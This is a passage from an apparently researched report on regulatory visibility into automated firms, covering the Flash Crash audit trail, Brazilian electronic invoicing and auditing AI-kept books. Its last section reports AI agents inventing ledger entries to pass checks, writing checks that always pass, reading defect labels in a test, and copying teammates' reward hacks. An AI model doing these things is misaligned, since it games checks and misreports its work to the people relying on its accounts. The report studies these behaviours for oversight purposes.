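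Nanex, a market-data company, blamed high-frequency traders. In its account, which NexusFi quotes, the crash started at 2:42:44, when one or more of these firms reached the limit of how many contracts they were willing to hold and abruptly sold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's account-level records in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling.

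Another suspect emerged in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house near London. On the day of the crash he had placed large orders to sell E-mini contracts, worth about $200 million in total, and changed or replaced them some 19,000 times before cancelling them. This practice, called spoofing, is meant to make other traders believe that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. His part in the crash is less certain, because by the prosecutors' account he had switched off his trading program about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

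These explanations are compatible, but nobody has established how much each contributed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had already concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Sarao's orders were in the exchange's records, yet the joint report does not mention him. Regulators took years to recognise him as a manipulator, even though they had complete data on the market where the crash began.

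### A record of every order

On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database for orders in shares and share options. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) argues that existing records were too limited for investigators. The SEC first wanted firms to report most of the data in real time. After firms objected to the cost, it adopted a rule on 11 July 2012 that let them report the next morning.

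The SEC's 2012 rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design the database, called the consolidated audit trail, together. The SEC approved their plan on 15 November 2016, according to FINRA (2026). The first contractor missed its deadlines, and a FINRA subsidiary replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in stages from 2020, and the exchanges declared the database complete in July 2024, 12 years after the rule and 14 years after the crash.

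Exchanges and brokers send a record each time they receive, forward, change, cancel or complete an order. The operator uses an identifier in each record to join the records into one history. If a broker splits an order among three exchanges, an investigator can see all the pieces. A separate code identifies the customer, so the investigator can also follow that customer's trading across several brokers.

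The 2010 crash happened on a Thursday. If the same thing happened under the current timetable, officials would receive the records as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crash and recovery | Thursday 6 May, 2:32 to about 3 p.m. |
| Firms report their orders | Friday 7 May, 8 a.m. |
| The operator tells firms about errors | Friday 7 May, noon |
| Regulators can see unprocessed data | Monday 10 May, 8 a.m. |
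| Firms send corrections | Tuesday 11 May, 8 a.m. |
| Regulators can see corrected, linked histories | Friday 14 May, 8 a.m. |

This is a large improvement on months of requests and conversions. But the database covers only shares and options, so it would have no record of the E-mini trades in which the crash began, and investigators would still have to combine it with futures data from another regulator. The database also omits some spoken offers on exchange floors, at least until July 2030.

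Regulators can see cancelled orders across all the stock exchanges only in the audit trail, which makes it their main tool for finding spoofing there. In December 2022 the SEC credited it with exposing a front-running scheme in which an employee of an asset manager allegedly tipped off a trader about large orders before placing them. The SEC put the profits at $47 million or more. SEC staff also used the database to study the January 2021 frenzy in GameStop shares, and published their report that October, almost nine months later. Much of the report dealt with other matters and the database was unfinished, but the case suggests that assembling the data was only part of the delay.

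### Cost, courts and privacy

The 2016 plan projected about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 610 billion per trading day. Options were a major reason for the difference. According to the SEC, options price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 244 billion in March 2025.

The system was supposed to cost about $56 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was $248 million, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief". However, costs had grown much less than the number of records. After two rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly a dollar per million events at 2024 volumes. The budget excludes what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

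Exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the database's costs, buyers' brokers pay a third and sellers' brokers pay a third. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of this split because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The database then ran on reserves collected under the cancelled model. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that bars exchanges from creating a new fee to pass their share directly to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, returned to court over it within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the database's creation.

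Privacy was the other main objection. The original plan would have put names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same system as people's trades. Critics feared hackers and warrantless government searches. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the association's president calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and reports that a data lapse at the SEC strengthened the case for removing personal details.

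The SEC gradually removed customers' personal details. In 2020 it excused brokers from reporting social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete what they had already collected. An investigator who sees suspicious trading now has the customer's code but must ask the broker for the name. That seems reasonable for most inquiries, because the extra step comes only after the investigator has found a customer to ask about. It works less well for foreign customers, who may have several codes if they used different identity documents with different brokers.

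Deleting old data to save on storage could do more harm. In December 2025, the exchanges proposed a package of changes. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* says the package would cut costs by $55 million to $73 million a year. In March 2026, the SEC approved amendments that cap spending and let the exchanges delete data more than three years old. Under such a rule, records from May 2010 could have been lost almost two years before prosecutors charged Sarao, unless an investigator had already copied them.

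A bigger redesign is under way. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' association SIFMA blames the cost overruns on how the exchanges run the system and wants the SEC to take over. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes on the governing committee. In August Atkins announced that he would rescind the 2012 rule (Roland, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed to own the database itself, with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

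Congress would then have a reason to question the budget each year. Investors would probably still pay, because the law requires the SEC to recover its funding through fees on exchanges, which pass them on to brokers and their customers. Firms would report substantially the same information, so the proposal would do little to help officials during a crash. Morton (2026), an investor who wrote to the SEC in April, asked for live reporting instead.

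### Recording a crash and stopping one

The database lets officials explain events after they end. The steepest part of the 2010 crash took about four and a half minutes. Even if the database had received every order immediately, an official would have needed to notice the problem, identify its cause and find someone with authority to act within that time.

By contrast, CME's software paused trading automatically. It checked whether the next trade would set off a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If the chain would have pushed the price outside a fixed range, the software stopped matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, so new buy orders could arrive during the five-second pause, though a person would not have had time to investigate anything. The software did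 not need to identify the large seller or detect Sarao's spoofing, and CME did not have to report to anyone first.

CME credits its own pause with ending the fall, and the timing supports the claim. A CME Group comparison shows that futures and shares moved almost together until 2:45:28, when futures stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such pause, continued down. The joint report also dates the recovery from the pause. Buyers might have returned then anyway, and a single event can't rule that out.

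Stock exchanges had market-wide circuit breakers, but these were designed for slower and larger falls. The Dow never fell 10%, the lowest trigger, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Regulators fixed this far sooner than they built the database. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute pauses in large companies' shares when a price moved 10% within five minutes. It later replaced these pauses with price bands that move during the day. CME has also refined its system. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* describes a newer version that pauses related options along with the futures.

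Trading pauses can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015 stock exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held many of the halted shares. A pause in one market can also push orders into another, as happened with Accenture's shares in 2010. Regulators still need trading records to punish manipulators and write better rules, because pauses don't help with either.

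Pausing trading requires only a price, a limit and control of the trading venue, while explaining a crash requires nearly every record, with reliable times. Under the new proposal, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could both comply and still differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for trading programs to react many times, so even a complete record might not show which firm acted first.

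### Why a trade is easier to record than a company

Trading suits this kind of record unusually well. An order has a few standard parts, such as the security, the price, the quantity and whether the customer is buying or selling. Much of the industry already sends orders in a common electronic format called FIX, but the audit trail accepts several formats, and SEC staff have found that converting them causes problems later. The exchanges and brokers that handle orders must also register with the SEC, so officials know who has to report.

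Even with all these advantages, the database took 12 years to complete and went far over budget. An automated firm's activities would be much harder to record. It might design a product, rewrite a supply contract and move its software to a subsidiary in the same afternoon, and no standard message describes any of these. Some of its partners might be unregistered or abroad. Officials would also have to know in advance which details mattered.

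A trading pause would also be hard to copy outside an exchange. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds because every order passes through its computers and a short wait does little harm. A haulage company has no single point where all its work can be paused, and stopping it could leave food in parked lorries. A bank or cloud provider could cut off a firm's payments or computing, but it would need a trigger as simple as a price limit. A sudden rise in activity might only mean the firm had found customers. Payments and sales are the parts of a business that most resemble trades, and some tax authorities already collect standardised electronic invoices almost as soon as firms issue them.

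## Brazil's electronic invoices and near-real-time tax reporting

Brazil's tax authorities receive a record of most sales of goods between businesses before the goods leave the seller. By contrast, the newest tax returns used in BEA's September 2026 GDP update covered 2023. Brazil's system is the best evidence that delays of this length are largely a choice, because millions of ordinary companies have used it for years.

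The system grew out of the ICMS, a value-added tax (VAT) that Brazil's states collect. Under a VAT, each business charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has already paid on its purchases. At a rate of 20%, a shop that buys a desk for 100 reais and sells it for 150 would charge its customer 30 reais in tax, deduct the 20 it paid its supplier, and owe 10. The shop needs an invoice from its supplier to claim the deduction, so it has a reason to insist on one, but its customer doesn't have that reason because they can't deduct the tax.

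### One sale through the system

Suppose a furniture maker in the state of Bahia sells desks to a retailer in Pernambuco. The seller's software fills in a standard file, called an NF-e, with the two companies' tax numbers and the products, quantities, prices and tax. The software signs the file digitally and sends it to Bahia's finance department, whose computers check it and normally return an authorisation code within seconds. EDICOM's *Characteristics of the electronic invoice in Brazil* explains that the seller needs this code before shipping and must send a printed version of the invoice with the goods.

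Bahia then forwards the invoice to the buyer's state, according to Tech in Brazil's *How to Issue a Nota Fiscal Eletrônica*. The retailer can download its own copy from a national repository, a service that handled more than two million requests an hour in 2018, according to a presentation published by CIAT (2018), an association of tax administrations. When the retailer sells a desk to a consumer, it sends the authorities a similar file called an NFC-e.

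Authorisation confirms that the document is in order but does not verify that the desks exist. The main checks come when companies file their tax ledgers, which most do monthly. If the furniture maker's invoices for March add up to R$2 million but its ledger lists sales of R$1.6 million, software can flag the missing R$400,000. It can also flag a retailer that deducts tax on an invoice no one issued.

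| Record | When officials receive it |
|---|---|
| Invoice for goods sold to another business | Before the goods leave |
| Receipt for goods sold to a consumer | Normally at the time of sale |
| Tax ledger, or the simpler return for small firms | Monthly |
| Full accounting journal | Once a year, around the middle of the following year |
| Findings of a tax audit | Possibly years later |

Officials can therefore see a sale within seconds, but a loan the furniture maker took out in January might not reach them through its accounting journal for almost 18 months.

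### Coverage, results and costs

Brazil introduced the NF-e, its electronic invoice, in 2005 and a consumer version in 2013. Serpro, the state company that hosts the national repository, counted more than 22 billion authorised NF-e by July 2019. By October 2025, about 2.64 million businesses were issuing them.

Services have been harder to cover because companies declare them separately to each municipality. This would matter for automated firms, many of which might sell nothing physical. Brazil is now replacing several consumption taxes with two that cover both goods and services, and an official technical note, *Reforma Tributária do Consumo* (2025), adapts the invoice format to the new taxes.

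The best evidence on tax compliance comes from Bahia, which made shops adopt the consumer version in stages between 2017 and 2019. Shops had previously recorded sales on a device that was easy to tamper with and had to be inspected in person. Escolástico (2026), in *Impact of the Implementation of NFC-E and the Nota Premiada Bahia Program*, used records from about 108,000 companies to compare the sales that retailers and wholesalers reported before and after the change. The new receipts raised retailers' reported sales by 6.75%, and by as much as 10.7% among retailers whose suppliers had not already paid the tax on their behalf. These figures are probably too low, because some of the wholesalers in the comparison group also had to issue the new receipts.

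Companies in towns with fewer than 20,000 people reported no more than before. Shops can still sell without a receipt if customers don't ask for one, so Bahia also enters receipts in a lottery with R$13 million in prizes a year. In the six months after a town had its first winner, the value of receipts rose by about 7.6% in the smallest towns and 12.8% in towns of 20,000 to 50,000 people.

Evidence from elsewhere in Brazil is mixed. *Efeitos do programa de Nota Fiscal eletrônica sobre o aumento da arrecadação* (2019) found that tax collection rose in the state of Goiás because fewer companies defaulted. But *Electronic Invoice for Services* found no increase in service-tax revenue per person in the most populous municipalities, and *O Impacto da Nota Fiscal Eletrônica* could not confirm a gain in tax revenue from the drinks industry in São Paulo. Drinks makers often pay the tax for the whole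 supply chain in advance, which would leave less evasion for electronic invoices to prevent.

*Brazil Reaps Benefits of Digitizing its Invoices*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), reports a larger gain of 9.8% in tax revenue in states that joined the bank's modernisation programme, compared with states that had not yet joined. The bank lent Brazilian states $586 million between 2008 and 2018 to modernise their tax departments, and is therefore assessing its own programme. The loans also paid for training and new equipment, so invoices may account for only part of the gain. An official in Bahia's finance ministry says auditors used to pick five or six companies out of every hundred, but software now checks all of them.

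The development bank also says that the reforms lowered companies' compliance costs, because they no longer print invoices in triplicate or wait for hours at roadside inspection posts. A small company still has to pay for software, since each invoice needs many data fields. This cost would be negligible for an automated firm because its sales records would already be digital.

### Italy and the European Union

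Since January 2019 Italian businesses have had to send their invoices, including those to consumers, through the tax agency's platform, according to the European Commission. Very small businesses were exempt at first. Sellers generally have 12 days after a sale to send the invoice, so Italian officials learn of a sale later than Brazilian officials do. A business that accepts an invoice from outside the platform can lose its tax deduction. Italy's finance ministry estimated that the system raised VAT revenue by between €1.7 billion and €2.1 billion in 2019, while running it costs up to €20 million a year.

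The European Union plans to collect similar data on sales between businesses in different member countries, partly to stop "missing trader" fraud. These sales carry no VAT at the border, so a fraudster can buy phones from another member country for €1 million and sell them at home for €950,000 plus €190,000 in VAT. If the fraudster disappears before paying the VAT, the profit is €140,000, even though the phones sold for less than they cost. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025) puts the annual loss from such fraud at €40 billion to €60 billion.

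From 1 July 2030, a seller will have to issue an electronic invoice within ten days of a cross-border sale and send the data to its tax authority at the same time. The buyer will have to report the purchase within five days of receiving the invoice, unless its country waives this requirement. The data will include the seller's bank account, so officials can trace payments as well as goods. National authorities will share the data automatically through a central system, according to eucrim's *New Legislation*. An official could see within days that a company registered last week had bought €1 million of phones.

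The deadlines are looser than they first appear because a seller can combine a month's sales to one customer in a single invoice, due ten days after the month ends, so a sale on 1 July might not reach officials until 10 August, 40 days later. Countries can also decide whether to collect data on domestic sales this quickly.

The European Commission proposed the plan in 2022, and countries with their own real-time systems, such as Italy, have until 2035 to bring them into line with it, according to the Commission's *Adoption of the VAT in the Digital Age package* (2025). That would be about as long as American exchanges took to complete their database of share orders. The United States would need longer, because it has no VAT and businesses do not send their invoices to the federal tax authority.

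### Estimating output from invoices

Chile has gone furthest in using invoices for economic statistics. Its central bank receives about three million invoices a day, covering every sale between firms in the previous 24 hours, according to *Invoices rather than surveys* (Acevedo, Luttini and colleagues, 2023). Sellers describe their products in their own words, so the bank's researchers trained a program to sort the descriptions into about 300 categories. When they tested it on items that a person had already labelled, it chose the right category about 95% of the time. Most of these items sold often or for large sums, so the program may do worse on unusual products.

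The Chilean data don't include sales to households. The researchers estimate household spending from what shops buy, which works as long as the shops' stocks don't change much.

*Nowcasting Economic Activity with Microdata* (Vivanco, Levenier and Briones) used invoices and digital payments to estimate the annual growth of Chile's economy each month before the official figure came out. Over 36 months, its typical error was about 34% smaller than with conventional methods. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Nowcasting Economic Activity* (Peña, Jara and Sierra, 2025) found that electronic tax records were among the best predictors.

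This helps finance ministries and central banks, but both teams were trying to predict the official growth figure, which statisticians still have to compile from fuller records. The Banco Central de Chile publishes its invoice-based sales figures for individual industries as experimental statistics and warns that they may need large revisions. Brazil's revenue service similarly warns that the average daily online sales figures in its *Boletim NF-e* may change because companies cancel invoices and auditors correct them.

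In Italy, the employers' federation Confindustria and the software company TeamSystem publish a "real time" index of turnover. According to Confindustria's *Methodological note RTT Index* (2024), the index uses invoices from about 200,000 of TeamSystem's corporate customers, out of just over a million Italian corporations. The sample is large, but companies that buy TeamSystem's software may differ from the rest.

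Statisticians can also misread invoice data when the rules change. Bahia's retailers reported 6.75% more sales after the new receipts were introduced, but much of the increase was probably trade that shops had previously hidden rather than new business.

### False invoices and missing ones

A fraudster can also use the system to make a fake sale look official. The fraudster registers a shell company, obtains an authorised invoice for R$1 million of steel that doesn't exist, and gives it to a real manufacturer. The manufacturer deducts the tax shown on the invoice, and the shell company closes without paying it. The invoice matches the manufacturer's ledger. This is a legibility gap, because officials have every document on time but can't tell that the sale was false.

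They can look for other signs. A company that sells steel without buying any is suspicious, as is one that never pays for transport. The fraudster can respond by setting up more shell companies to "supply" the first one. Keeping such a network consistent is laborious for people, which has helped investigators, but an AI system might do it in minutes.

Electronic invoices work well against some kinds of fraud. Prosecutors allege that First Brands invented invoices to large retailers and borrowed against them. In Brazil, each retailer could have downloaded any invoice that carried its tax number and formally denied that the purchase took place. This check doesn't catch the false steel invoice because the buyer is part of the fraud.

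Much of what an automated firm does might produce no invoice. If one AI system designs a product and another in the same company sets its price and writes its advertising, nobody has sold anything. A foreign company that sells advice online to a Brazilian business doesn't issue an invoice through Brazil's system either, so officials have to rely on the buyer to declare the purchase.

Barter is harder to track. Suppose one company gives another R$5 million of computing time in return for data. Tax law generally treats this as two sales, and if both companies issue invoices, officials will see the sales at whatever price the companies chose. If neither does, there may be no bank payment to reveal the exchange. Prepaid computing credits raise a similar problem, because buying them produces an invoice, but the buyer might then use them to pay other companies.

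### Who may see the data

Tax departments promise to keep invoices confidential, which limits how other agencies can use them. An early guide from Sefaz-ES, the finance department of Espírito Santo, limited access to the buyer, the seller and the tax authorities involved. Escolástico had to work on the Bahia department's own computers, with random numbers in place of the companies' identities. The anonymized data were enough to measure a policy's effect, but a regulator looking for one fast-growing firm would need the names.

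Even harmless totals can be hard to get. In 2021 a Brazilian appeals body, the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações, considered a request for the number of invoices issued in each state since 2016. Officials had refused it at earlier stages because extracting the figures would take extra work (*Decisão nº 131/2021/CMRI*, 2021).

Chile's daily transfers to its central bank show that governments can share invoices for statistics if the law allows it. Sharing them with every regulator would be more dangerous, because invoices show what a newspaper buys, which lawyers a company hires and who supplies a political party. They can also identify private citizens, since Bahia requires a tax number on receipts for home deliveries and for purchases of R$500 or more.

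Brazilian states can refuse to authorise invoices from a company whose tax registration is suspended, and the company then can't legally ship its goods. The effect is similar to a trading pause on a financial exchange. This power might help officials contain an automated firm that was doing harm, but a government could equally use it against a critic. It would have little effect on a firm that delivers its product online, because the firm has no goods to ship.

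### A firm that opens a new company every week

Suppose an automated firm in Brazil sells spare parts for lorries. Every Monday it opens a new subsidiary and moves its customers there, and every Friday it closes the old one. Each subsidiary sells R$300,000 of parts during its week.

Officials would see every sale as it happened, including the parts, the price and both companies' tax numbers. They would see payments for goods between the subsidiaries and the rest of the economy far sooner than any American agency could. The monthly ledger would be less useful because it would be due after the subsidiary had closed, and officials might have nobody to ask about a mistake.

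The invoices would not show that the 52 subsidiaries were one business. Each would look like a tiny company that failed, while the group sold R$15.6 million of parts a year, more than three times the R$4.8 million limit for Brazil's simplified tax scheme for small firms. Subsidiaries can't join the scheme, but officials can enforce that rule only if they know who owns each company, and an invoice has no field for the owner. If the firm registered the companies in different people's names, officials would have to connect them through shared customers, suppliers or bank accounts.

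Trade inside the group could also inflate the totals. If the firm passed the same R$300,000 of parts through five subsidiaries before selling them to a customer, without a markup, there would be six invoices totaling R$1.8 million. Subtracting each company's purchases from its sales would remove the double counting, as long as all six companies were in the system.

Slower registration might not stop the firm from changing companies every week. Each subsidiary needs a tax registration and a digital certificate before it can issue an invoice, but the firm could get these for dozens of subsidiaries in advance. Limiting how many companies one owner may register each year would work better, if officials could identify the owner.

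Even then, they might not know why the companies traded with each other. An invoice from one subsidiary to another for R$200,000 of "logistics consulting" could bill for real work, shift profit or support a false deduction. To find out, an auditor would need the contract and some evidence of the work. AI may not help much with this yet, since Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, found that AI auditors did no better overall than strong rule-based checks on synthetic Brazilian filings.

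## Accounts kept by AI and the people who must audit them

A Brazilian tax auditor who doubts a R$200,000 consulting invoice needs the contract and some sign that anyone did the work. Auditors of company accounts likewise gather audit evidence, meaning the documents, confirmations and tests that support their opinion on the accounts. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion without repeating the work. If AI systems kept the books of a large automated firm, the audit might be the main outside check on those books.

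### How an audit reaches an opinion

Auditors give an opinion on whether accounts are free of material misstatement (errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions), not on whether they are exactly right. A common rule of thumb puts the limit at around 5% of pre-tax profit, so a company that earned $100 million before tax could have $4 million of errors and still get a clean opinion.

Double-entry bookkeeping provides the first check. A company records each transaction in at least two accounts, and the two sides must balance. If it sells $1,000 of parts on credit, it adds $1,000 to its sales and $1,000 to what customers owe. The totals won't match if a bookkeeper records only one side, but they will if the bookkeeper records both sides of a sale that never happened, so auditors also need evidence from outside the books.

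Auditors usually examine the largest transactions and a sample of the rest. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is false. A random sample of 60 has about a 45% chance of including a false one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. These odds are almost the same whether the company issued 30,000 invoices or 30 million. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare fraud. If one invoice in 10,000 is false, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including a false one.

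For each invoice in the sample, the auditor looks for the customer's order, the delivery note and the payment. Tracing ledger entries back to documents in this way shows whether recorded sales took place. To find debts or sales that the company left out, the auditor has to start from the documents and check that each one is recorded in the ledger. This is harder because the auditor can't sample documents that the company has hidden.

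The auditor also asks outsiders to confirm balances, such as how much a bank holds for the company or how much a customer owes it. The replies go straight to the auditor so that the company can't alter them. Confirmations are strong evidence, but they cover only what the auditor asked about, so a First Brands customer could have confirmed an invoice without knowing whether the company had sold it twice.

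Last, auditors look at how the company divides its work. If one employee orders goods, another checks that they arrived and a third pays for them, a thief needs accomplices. Accountants call this separation of duties. When auditors find that a company keeps to it, they can test fewer transactions.

| Step | What it assumes about speed | What it assumes about independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The company works in much the same way all year | Very little |
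| Tracing entries to documents | Forging a consistent set of documents takes a long time | Suppliers, carriers or customers wrote some of the documents |
| Outside confirmation | The company can wait days or weeks for replies | The bank or customer has no reason to lie for the company |
| Separation of duties | Roles change slowly enough for the auditor to test them | Colleagues will rarely agree to cheat together, and some would report it |
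| Interviews with staff | People remember what they did | People who know different things might contradict one another |

Faster software could fix some of the problems of speed, such as by letting a bank's computer confirm a balance in seconds. Forgery is more worrying, because an AI system could write an order, a delivery note and a month of matching emails for a false sale in less time than an auditor needs to read them. Independent sources of evidence are harder to replace, because an automated firm may have no staff to interview, and its customers might be other automated firms that run on the same AI model.

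### How well AI keeps books

In 2025 Penrose, which sells AI accounting software, published AccountingBench, a test in which AI agents closed the monthly books of one real software company. Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. Errors from the early months stayed in the books and compounded. When the accounts failed a check, some agents invented entries to make it pass. Penrose had a commercial interest, it tested only one company, and the models are long out of date, but the same thing could happen with any check that the bookkeeper can see in advance.

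A larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026. It has 160 tasks, written by 42 experienced accountants and set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. Mercor, which hires experts to produce data for AI developers, built the test with Ramp, which sells its own AI accounting product. The agent receives a short request like one a manager might send, finds the relevant files and submits an answer, which an AI judge marks against about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

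Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, at 56.4%. Each of the nine models tried every task eight times, but no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right even once. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got about four tasks (2.6%) entirely right all eight times. Consistency matters more in bookkeeping than in most office work because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances.

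These scores probably understate how well AI handles ordinary bookkeeping. The designers selected tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly, and the agents, unlike junior accountants, could not ask anyone questions. Developers have also released stronger models since July.

Accounts can balance and still be wrong, as one published example shows. An agent built on Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. The detailed ledger and the main accounts both showed a balance of zero, so the agent concluded that they agreed and that the firm only needed to relabel $2,950 of entries. But both records omitted $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers, which the firm had booked as an ordinary expense instead of as an advance to the client. The agent had found the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money.

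More often, the top three models found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by these models and attributed none to misuse of the software and 59% to 79%, depending on the model, to faulty reasoning. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

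*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar pattern in a different kind of work. Its test, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model, such as a forecast or valuation, from scratch. To pass, the agent has to get every answer right and produce a workbook that a colleague could follow and change. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working through OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks. When only the answers were graded, the most accurate agent succeeded on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above.

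Stronger models make different mistakes from weaker ones. Among agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the wrong attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. One agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large. Faults in construction often leave an error message or a blank cell, but a spreadsheet based on a misreading shows no such sign, so an auditor has to know what the company meant to calculate to find the mistake.

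The agents' own checks were often worthless. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the previous five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had a summary cell that could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken. On harder tasks, the agents also wrote long nested formulas that Poeltl and colleagues found very hard to review.

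Agents also struggle to keep running totals in their own notes. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) gave them hundreds of messages about who had paid for what and asked who owed whom once the debts had cancelled out. On the longest problems, the best memory system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 16% of the time. Ordinary accounting software does this arithmetic without error once someone has entered the transactions, so the result is mainly a reason to make AI systems use a proper ledger.

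### AI auditors against fixed rules

In a November 2026 study, Theodoro and Theodoro tested AI as an auditor of synthetic Brazilian filings. Their software creates a year of invoices, ledgers and tax filings for a fictional company and plants defects in them. It then measures the auditor's mistakes in money, counting the expected fine for each missed defect and R$250 of a professional's time for each false alarm.

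The first test used 30 companies, each with two defects. One was mechanical, such as a duplicated entry or a total that did not add up. The other needed judgement, such as a personal expense in the company's books.

| Auditor | Mechanical defects found | Judgement defects found | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93% | 0% | R$9,140 |
| Better AI agent (gemini-hydrogen) | 58% | 58% | R$12,331 |
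| Other AI agent (deepseek-v4-pro) | 53% | 29% | R$13,955 |
| No audit | 0% | 0% | R$24,360 |

The rules found none of the judgement defects because nobody had written rules for them. The agents could run the same rules, but in about 40% of attempts they used all 60 permitted steps without reporting anything. Combining the rules' findings with the better agent's would have cut the average loss to R$5,073, which suggests that auditors should always run the rules first rather than leave that choice to the agent.

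Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because they later discovered that the agents could open a file that labelled the defects. In most of the runs they examined, the agents had read it. The 58% may therefore be too high, particularly for the defects that needed judgement.

They then hid the labels, added scanned documents and wrote four more rules, aimed at the judgement defects. With clean scans, the stronger rules lost R$108 per company and the best agent lost R$5,699. With badly degraded scans, the rules lost R$4,937 and the agent R$5,986, but that difference was too uncertain to show which was better. The comparison also favours the rules because the people who wrote them knew which kinds of defect the test contained, whereas a real auditor doesn't know what a fraudster will try.

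A third round used 60 new companies. A program meant to verify the planted defects could confirm only 121 of the 123, and under the preregistered plan this made the whole round exploratory as well. In the best arrangement, an AI model only read the scanned pages and passed the text to the fixed rules, which brought the average loss down to R$682. With ordinary text-recognition software and the same rules, the average loss was R$4,514. Letting an AI agent investigate after the rules had run brought the loss to R$3,835, but the agent found only nine more real defects and raised 123 more false alarms.

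The test also included defects whose descriptions had been reworded so that the rules' keywords no longer matched. An AI agent found 20 of 45 such defects, which were of three kinds. A rule with new keywords would have found them all, but somebody would first have had to notice the new wording. For an automated firm that changed its business every few weeks, writing the rules could itself cause a delay. An AI agent would adapt sooner, but it would raise about 14 false alarms for each extra defect it found, if the third round is a guide.

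### Separating duties among AI agents

A company could have one AI agent place orders, another check deliveries and a third make payments. This protects the company only if the agents don't follow one another into wrongdoing. In November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how readily agents do follow one another in this way, using 20,111 agents.

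The tasks were programming problems, each with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the faulty test. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see a record in which a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

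The 94% figure would undermine separation of duties, which relies on two parties deciding independently. If two agents each broke a rule 7% of the time and decided independently, both would break it in about 0.5% of cases. If the second copied the first 94% of the time, both would break it in 6.6% of cases, so the second agent would add almost no protection.

Leaving approval to a separate agent with a different job worked much better. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. However, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still went on to cheat. In accounting, such a reviewer would keep nearly every false entry out of the books, but other bookkeepers who saw the attempts might learn the method. A large firm could generate thousands of attempts, and the few that the reviewer approved would look like accepted practice.

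Vaid also found ways to reduce the copying. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents still copied it. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%.

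A company can separate AI agents in ways that would be impractical with people. It can replace the bookkeeping agent after every task, hide rejected entries from other agents, and choose a reviewer built by a different developer. But a ledger is meant to be shared, so the agent that closes the books in June has to read what another agent entered in May, including any false entries the reviewer missed.

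No agent kept accounts in these experiments, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often one would arise in a real company. But Penrose's agents invented entries to pass a check without any teammate to copy, which suggests that cheating can start on its own in bookkeeping too.

### What it costs to check

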